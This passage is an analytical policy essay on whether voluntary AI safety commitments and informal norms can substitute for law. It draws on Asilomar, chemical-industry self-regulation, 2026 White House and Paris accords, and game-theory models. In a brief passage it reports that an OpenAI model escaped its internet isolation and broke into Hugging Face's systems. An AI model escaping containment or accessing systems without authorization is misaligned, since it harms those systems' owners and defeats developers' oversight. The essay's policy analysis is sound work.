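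The communities Ostrom studied could start with a small fine, which made it easier to punish a neighbor without starting a feud. AI developers have no equivalent penalty. A critical article may do a company little harm, and cutting off all cooperation with it would be so drastic that rivals would hesitate to do it.

### What happened after Asilomar

Biologists once restrained their own research on a new technology before any law required it. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

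About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. They also agreed to keep postponing a few experiments, including ones with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

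The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Researchers had to follow them to keep their grants, but compliance was voluntary for companies that took no federal money. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, some of which would have covered these companies. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, and new evidence suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared. Senator Edward Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn, and Congress passed none of the bills. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did make the guidelines binding within its limits.

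The episode supports the claim that informal rules adapt well. As evidence about risk improved, the NIH began relaxing the guidelines within three years, without waiting for Congress. The episode is weaker evidence that norms can work without the state, because the NIH is a government agency and withholding grants is a serious penalty. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal research funding after he gave two patients abroad an experimental recombinant DNA treatment in 1980 without his university's approval. Norms worked alone mainly during the roughly seven-month pause before the meeting.

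Competing companies would find even that pause harder. The biologists published their methods, and many depended on the same funder. They might miss a discovery by waiting, but they had other experiments to do in the meantime. A frontier developer guards its methods and has investors to satisfy, and the potentially dangerous work is its main business. It would also have to trust that its rivals had stopped.

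### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a better test of self-regulation by companies. President Trump signed it with six technology executives on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

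webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or summarizes nearly the whole text, which calls for four layers of controls and audits. Companies should monitor what their frontier models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These internal controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should separately assess whether they work. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

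The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The accord says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the companies committed to them either way.

Like the voluntary promises that seven companies made at the White House in 2023, the accord contains no penalties. It has no deadlines either; the December 31 deadline for hiring auditors came later.

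Much of the accord describes what the signers already did. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that top laboratories already had the kind of internal controls the accord recommends, and that these sometimes failed. One OpenAI model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A promise to have controls would not have prevented this, but an outside auditor might have found the weakness before the model exploited it.

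The external audit is therefore the most valuable part of the accord, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favorable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. If developers choose and pay their auditors, competition could easily favor lenient ones.

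Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". According to Basu, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled. Amodei, however, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

Sacks sees the accord as largely taking the place of legislation, while Amodei sees it as preparing the way for legislation. The sentence about future laws let people with either view sign, which probably made agreement easier but leaves the companies' intentions unclear. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

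### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on November 9, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of a broader declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Canadian government said the declaration was still open to new signers, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The three extra governments may therefore have signed later, but that would not explain why Sakana AI is missing.

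OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Google and Meta signed Trump's but not Macron's, and Microsoft did the reverse. The United States government did not sign in Paris, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. No Chinese company signed either document.

The Paris Call is weaker than the White House accord on outside testing, because developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They promise more in other respects, including mechanisms that can shut down a model, even during training or internal use, and sharing information about serious incidents. All signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help outsiders compare companies.

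The two documents also give governments different roles. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) reports a consensus on the need for "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Its signers commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. The Paris Call is therefore a voluntary commitment that anticipates binding rules, which is closer to Amodei's position than to Sacks's. Until those rules exist, it has the same weakness, as Stanciuc reports that it sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power.

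### Penalties without a state

To show that norms can substitute for law, defenders of this view need a case in which a leading developer broke a safety norm, suffered a penalty large enough to change its behavior, and had no reason to fear the government. A case in which the developer feared legislation doesn't count, because the state still influenced its behavior. Meeting the December 31 deadline doesn't count either if companies do so mainly to stay on good terms with the White House.

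Such penalties exist in other industries. Many business customers won't buy software from a company that hasn't passed a SOC 2 examination, a private audit of its security controls, even where no law requires one. Desai reports that the accountants' body behind SOC 2 and the startup AIUC now offer SOC 2 together with a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. This could give developers a strong commercial reason to accept audits. But customers mostly pay to protect themselves. A bank wants to know whether an AI agent will leak its data, and may care much less whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a weapon.

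Payment card companies go further by enforcing their own security rules for businesses that handle card data. A shop that breaks the rules can be fined or even lose the ability to take cards. The rules have force because few shops can do without Visa and Mastercard. Among the accord's signers, Nvidia comes closest to having that kind of leverage, since it could in principle stop selling chips to a developer that failed its audit. The accord doesn't call for this, and Nvidia would have to turn away a large customer.

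## The view that norms and law weaken each other

Some critics think that voluntary practices and formal rules weaken each other. They often make three claims together: that promises delay or dilute legislation, that leading developers turn their own habits into laws that burden rivals, and that law spoils practices that worked well without it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the three support different policies. Someone who thinks promises delay legislation will want binding rules sooner, while someone who thinks law spoils good practices will want fewer binding rules. Someone who worries about developers writing the rules could favor either position.

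### Promises that put off legislation

Legislators have limited time, and a public promise from companies makes a problem look as though somebody is already dealing with it. The promise also gives a bill's opponents a respectable reason to wait and see whether the companies keep their word. If the companies later abandon the promise, they may do so gradually, and the failure may never be obvious enough to revive the bill.

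The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this kind of bargain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Campaigning for a law is expensive, so an industry can prevent one by voluntarily providing enough of its benefits that the rest isn't worth a campaign. Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 10 and campaigning for it would cost 4. If companies voluntarily provide slightly more than 6, the law would add less than 4, and nobody has a reason to campaign. The public loses nothing in this example, because the law would also have left it with 6 after the cost of the campaign. But if the companies deliver only 2 while legislators believe they deliver 6, the public is worse off by 4.

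Much therefore depends on whether companies do what they promise, and the chemical industry has unusually good data on that. Public trust in American chemical companies fell during the 1980s, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a program mandatory for all members. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but a decade later it had not expelled any.

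King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with non-members, using the toxic emissions that facilities reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated whether each facility emitted more or less than expected for its size and branch of the industry.

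Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the estimate was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. That test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The safest conclusion is that the program did not make its members improve faster. Over a longer period, up to 2001, plants whose owners took part polluted about 16% more than comparable plants whose owners didn't. The program required no outside certification in those years.

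King and Lenox suggest that a voluntary code could do harm by creating a "smoke screen". Without a code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A shared code can hide those differences, because a careless company can adopt the same language as a careful one. AI safety frameworks carry the same risk if they all use similar headings. The problem would also be harder to detect in AI, since King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required factories to report their emissions, and nobody has comparable figures for AI developers.

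King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs discipline their members through pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

None of this shows that Responsible Care delayed legislation. In November 1990, about a year after the program began, President George H. W. Bush signed Clean Air Act amendments that greatly tightened controls on toxic air pollution. Congress evidently still thought stricter law was necessary.

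Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes a similar complaint about AI. The paper rates six arrangements, including the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices, on six requirements from political theory. Rost rates voluntary commitments by frontier developers worst, as failing on legitimacy, accountability, resilience and protection from arbitrary power, and as strained on the other two. The paper calls the commitments self-referential because developers define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition, and interpret the results.

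Rost was the only rater and acknowledges that six cases cannot separate the effect of powerful models from that of weak institutions. Some of the low ratings also follow almost by definition, since a promise that companies write for themselves will lack democratic authorization however well they keep it. The paper's examples are more useful than its ratings. When Anthropic revised its safety framework in May 2025, outside observers thought the changes weakened several commitments, but no outside body could demand a justification. This is a good reason to think promises are a poor replacement for law, but it doesn't show that legislators would have acted sooner if companies had made none.

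The history of AI legislation offers mixed evidence for this view. A few months after AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023, President Biden imposed reporting requirements by executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three states have since passed frontier AI laws. Congress has passed none, but it is also slow to legislate on subjects where companies have made no promises.

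Comparing industries with and without promises won't settle whether promises and law weaken each other. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that codes emerged only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or considered unsafe. Legislators are also most likely to regulate those industries, so promises and bills will tend to appear together whatever effect one has on the other.

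Tracking individual provisions would be a better test. The White House accord of September 2026 covers external audits but omits other subjects, such as whistleblower protection. If promises delay law, audit requirements should weaken or disappear from bills after September while provisions on other subjects survive. If norms make law easier to pass, audits should be among the first things legislators agree on. All three serious federal proposals so far include outside evaluation, which is weak evidence that norms support law, though a provision can stay in a bill for years without being enacted.

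### Developers as authors of the law

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the regulation meant to restrain them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. A leading AI developer could do this by supporting a law that made its existing safety practices compulsory. It already employs people to run tests and write safety reports, so the law would cost it little, while a smaller rival would have to build a department. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 25% at a company with $20 million.

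Critics on both the right and the left suspect Anthropic of something like this. In 2025 Amodei argued in *The New York Times* against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied that his approach would reduce competition for Anthropic and harm innovation, security and consumers. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) said he was again asking the government to apply his own proposals to every frontier company. On the left, Noah's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) called Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

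The timing of the big American developers' warnings also looks convenient. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that they come just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, erode the developers' commercial advantage. But the danger can be real even if the developers have a motive to exaggerate it. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, years before he had a company to protect.

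Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill is better evidence than a motive, because the company did not write it for the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators themselves if the payment didn't depend on the results.

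Hashim reports that safety advocates objected to the draft partly because evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI therefore expected evaluators to compete on leniency and price. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

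The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and it would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Any stronger rule would therefore need a new act of Congress. Hashim still thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security and the risks of automated AI research.

Anthropic at first defended the draft, and a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies". Within days the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals written as a bill. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.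 He said the risk thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He defended court review, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the government could abuse it.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects most of this explanation. Cimino had compared the court process to emergency action against workplace hazards. Mowshowitz replies that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the company, and that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

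Amodei acknowledged mistakes on December 7. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that he had not read the text and that he thought his team had gone beyond its intended task.

The draft fits the usual charge of capture poorly, because a company trying to burden its rivals would want demanding rules with high fixed costs. These rules were lenient and would have shielded OpenAI and Google from the government as much as they shielded Anthropic. Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration, and quotes Mowshowitz's view that the company feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. On this account, Anthropic was still acting in its own interest, but by weakening the law for the whole industry rather than using it against competitors.

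Amodei's defenders can also say that his public proposals would place a heavy burden on Anthropic. In June he called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that this would bring accusations of trying to lock in the company's dominance. His November principles, which include embedded evaluators and waiting periods, would burden it more. A company seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to propose that the government be able to block its most valuable product.

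This answer is incomplete, because a rule that is expensive for the company proposing it can still benefit that company if it costs competitors more. The alternative to Amodei's proposals may also be a stricter law rather than no law. Stanton reports that Democrats, whose leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, will take control of both houses of Congress in January. That gives every developer a reason to propose its own version early. However, frontier AI laws tend to spare small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the rivals that bear most of the burden can afford it.

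One way to detect capture is to compare a proposed law with its sponsor's practice. A captured law would require what the leading developer already does and be lenient about whatever that developer does badly. If norms mainly help legislators write better law, the leading developer should sometimes support duties it doesn't yet meet, and legislators should borrow from several companies and from outside critics. By this test, Amodei's proposed waiting period seems to count against capture, since it is several times longer than the one Anthropic follows. The company's private lobbying over the next year will be better evidence than his essays.

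### When law spoils a good practice

A legal penalty can weaken the reasons people already had for behaving well. Economists call this crowding out, and the best-known example comes from day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private centers for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centers then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more, and dropped it at the start of week 17. The other four never had a fine.

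| Average late pick-ups per center per week | Weeks 1–4 (before the fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in force) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. The popular explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation based on information. In this account, parents didn't know at first what would happen if they were late too often, and the center might have excluded their child. They inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed this after the fine was removed.

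The information explanation is the more worrying one for AI. A developer that ignores a safety norm can't be sure how employees, customers and governments will react. New York's $3 million maximum penalty might reassure a large company that the punishment is smaller than it had feared. But the comparison with the parents is limited, because paying the fine wouldn't protect the company from the other reactions.

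Fining late parents at day-care centers doesn't always backfire. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centers in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Deschamps and Pénin credit the fine's design. Officials consulted parents, emphasized the trouble that lateness caused for staff, and tied the amount to the length of the delay and the parents' income. They could also exclude a child as a last resort. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

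In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in online surveys. In their initial results, fines reduced the lateness people anticipated and did not produce the expected shift in moral concerns. People may predict their own lateness poorly, but the result is another reason not to treat the Haifa experiment as a general law.

Crowding out also requires that a norm already exist. If a developer publishes safety reports mainly to attract customers, it has no sense of duty for a penalty to destroy. The effect is more plausible among employees, since someone who tests models out of professional pride may care less once the legal department takes charge of the tests.

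Legal caution can reduce candor even if no one's motives change. A researcher might want to write that a test was inconclusive or that a safeguard had failed twice. If an error could bring a penalty and an admission could be used in court, the company's lawyers will prefer vaguer wording. The nonprofits' lawsuit, which used the companies' own warnings against them, probably strengthened that preference.

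In the late 1990s, companies hesitated to say whether their computers would cope with the year 2000, partly because they could be sued if they were wrong. Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998, which limited liability for honest mistakes in such statements but not for knowing falsehoods. Legal caution therefore depends partly on how laws are written, and legislators can reduce it by punishing concealment more heavily than honest mistakes.

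Companies may also treat a legal minimum as a target. Suppose five developers run 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 kinds of safety test, and a law then requires 5. If they all run exactly 5, the total rises from 20 to 25, but the most careful developer halves its testing. The result could be worse overall if that developer also has the most capable model. It would be more likely to cut back if it had run the extra tests to impress recruits than if it had needed the results, because recruits may stop noticing the difference once every company files the same kind of document.

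Researchers could test whether a law has weakened a practice by looking at what developers do beyond its requirements. If developers covered by the law cut these extra measures after it takes effect, and other developers do not, the law is a likely cause. If norms and law support each other, the extra measures should survive or grow. A repeal would also show whether the practice recovers. The Haifa parents did not return to their old habits when the fine ended, so legislators who try a token penalty and withdraw it if it fails may not get the earlier practice back.

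## Whether safety promises hold when rivals compete

A developer that keeps a safety promise can lose customers, researchers and investors to a rival that doesn't. There is less need for law if developers usually keep their promises despite this pressure. But if they keep them only when they have little to lose, legislators can't rely on those promises when the stakes are highest.

### Restraint as a repeated game

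In a simple game theory model, two developers decide in each round, perhaps every few months, whether to keep a safety promise or break it. If both keep it, each receives a payoff of R. If both break it, each receives a lower payoff, P. If only one breaks it, that developer receives the highest payoff, T, and its rival receives the lowest. In a single round, each developer gains by breaking the promise whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both kept it than if both broke it.

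Repetition can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose that one breach ends cooperation, so that both developers break the promise in every later round. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a developer gives to the next round relative to the current one. Keeping the promise forever is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Breaking it is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is worth at least as much as breaking it when

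d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Some invented payoffs show how the threshold moves.

| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize for breaking first | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Larger prize | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Larger prize, with an expected fine of 2 in every round of breach | 7 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 |

A promise that holds when the prize is modest can fail when the prize grows, even if the company's managers are as patient as before. A fine that is fairly small compared with the prize can restore the old threshold, because a developer that breaks the promise expects to keep paying. If the developer paid only once, for the first breach, the threshold would fall from 0.75 to about 0.67.

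The weight d reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If a developer thinks each round has a 30% chance that somebody wins and ends the race for good, d can't exceed 0.7, and restraint fails with the larger prize and without a fine. Most industries don't have to worry much about this, but AI developers do, because some of them expect models that can build their own successors.

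The formula also assumes that a rival notices a breach at once. If the rival instead notices with probability q after each round, and the cheating developer keeps receiving T until then, the threshold becomes (T − R)/(T − R + q(R − P)). With the modest prize, it rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if q is one half, and to 0.91 if q is one tenth. Better monitoring can therefore partly substitute for a fine, which is one reason outside evaluators matter even if they cannot punish anyone.

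The model leaves out a lot. There are more than two frontier developers, and some never made these promises. Companies can disagree about whether anyone has broken a promise. The payoffs include only what the developers gain and lose, so harm to the public counts only if it also hurts them. The penalty is also strange, because developers punish a rival's carelessness by becoming more careless themselves. Real companies can respond in other ways, such as by hiring a rival's disillusioned staff. Amodei's Race to the Top amounts to a claim that R is higher than it looks, because recruits and customers reward restraint.

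### What companies did after promising

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included having insiders and outsiders red-team their models, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting unreleased model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

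The best evidence on whether companies kept their promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

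OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average was 53.3%. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They scored next lowest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4%.

These scores measure published evidence rather than conduct, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but not explain how, because the details would help a thief. Some signers barely develop models, and Meta, one of the 11 companies that scored zero, was releasing the weights of its main models publicly at the time.

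Other scores may be too generous. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those got full scores because they had no such content to mark. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps that fitted a commitment even when the company's other actions conflicted with it. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms hides abuse from detection.

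All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public risk information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if companies most reliably keep the promises that help them sell their products.

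Competition didn't seem to lower the scores of the closest rivals, though. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the others. The members may hold each other to a higher standard, or large companies may publish more documents. The study also can't show what any of these companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that signers should publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment. This would help, especially if the reports separated new measures from old ones.

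The commitments that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 bear more directly on competition, because they include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below an intolerable level. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

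Many signers kept the promise to publish a safety framework, which is the easiest commitment to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Some of the signers without one were smaller developers that may not have had a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would finish the document within three months, but took about six.

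The promise not to develop or deploy is much harder to assess. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed one. If a company never announces a crossing, outsiders can't see it break the promise, and they can't tell whether its models are safe or its tests are lenient. The changes companies made to the wording of such promises as the race became closer are more useful evidence.

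### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set safety requirements for each level. The company would pause if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the requirements for them.

The 2023 policy allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development of AI. *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an anonymous critique, therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls this pause categorical, with no judgment required. In October 2024 Anthropic added an exception for less extreme circumstances. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk. It would have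 to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

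These clauses resemble the strategy in the repeated game in which one breach releases everyone else. In the game, the threat of losing a rival's cooperation deters the breach, but a reckless developer has no obvious reason to fear that OpenAI will lower its safeguards, and might even welcome it. The clause mainly protects OpenAI from being the only careful developer. If several companies have clauses like this, one careless release could loosen all their promises in turn, even if each company stayed a little safer than the one before it.

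Conditional promises still have some merit. Few people would believe a company that said it would accept falling behind forever, whatever its rivals did, and a company that admits in advance that it wouldn't is at least being candid. OpenAI's requirement of a public announcement also gives employees and journalists something specific to look for.

Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, the company will now pause only if its leaders judge that it is ahead of its rivals and consider the danger "material". Anthropic also turned its old commitments tied to capability thresholds into goals on a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". The company says it made the change because if one developer paused while others moved forward without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

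The argument against stopping alone is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. In a reply to a post on the forum LessWrong, RogerDearnaley gives the example of a company that thinks there is about an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If somebody will build it quickly anyway, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome by the company's own estimate. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he thinks it can be.

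But any developer can make this calculation. If three companies each believe that they are the most careful, all three will continue, and at least two of them are wrong. The argument also assumes that the rivals' speed is fixed. A pause by a leading company might make the others hurry less or give governments a reason to intervene, and in that case 80% and 60% are the wrong options to compare. Anthropic's own Race to the Top relies on rivals responding to its hiring and published research, and it would be odd if they did not also respond to its pauses.

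The new conditions also don't require a company in second place to pause, however dangerous its model is. In a close race, any company can plausibly say that it isn't the front-runner. Asking more of the leader makes some sense, since it can stop for a while without falling behind, but it makes the promise strongest when pausing would do a company the least competitive harm.

California's SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic made the change. The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company therefore risks a penalty if it breaks its framework, but not if it weakens the framework first. The law might encourage developers to promise less, though there is no evidence that it influenced Anthropic's decision.

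Anthropic's reputation did suffer, although it took most of a year. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organized a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February decision among their reasons. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's article *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

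People usually punish a breach of a norm this way, and the statement was more likely to hurt Anthropic because it came shortly before the company was due to sell shares to the public. But it's unclear what a company should learn from it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had never made as strong a promise about pausing, and the statement was not about them. If people criticize a company more for withdrawing a promise than its rivals for never making one, a company's safest policy is to promise very little.

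### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down several times in 2026 despite the looser wording, though The Next Web's timeline of that summer opens with Anthropic moving ahead. On June 5, Anthropic called for frontier developers to slow down together, but stopped short of pausing alone. Four days later it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark.

In early August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra would have critical cyber capabilities, and it slowed work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model meets the "critical" threshold in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

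OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as reasons for caution both Astra's possible crossing of the threshold and the July incident in which the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that by August 18 the company had paused frontier training and moved resources toward safety. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold and described the stronger safeguards this required. OpenAI had launched the model by September 11.

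This is probably the best example so far of a safety framework working as intended. OpenAI had written the threshold before it had a model that met it, and when one came close, the company said so and slowed down. It didn't use the clause about careless rivals, at least not publicly. But the delay lasted only weeks, and OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It had also just suffered a very public security failure, so it might have slowed down even without a framework.

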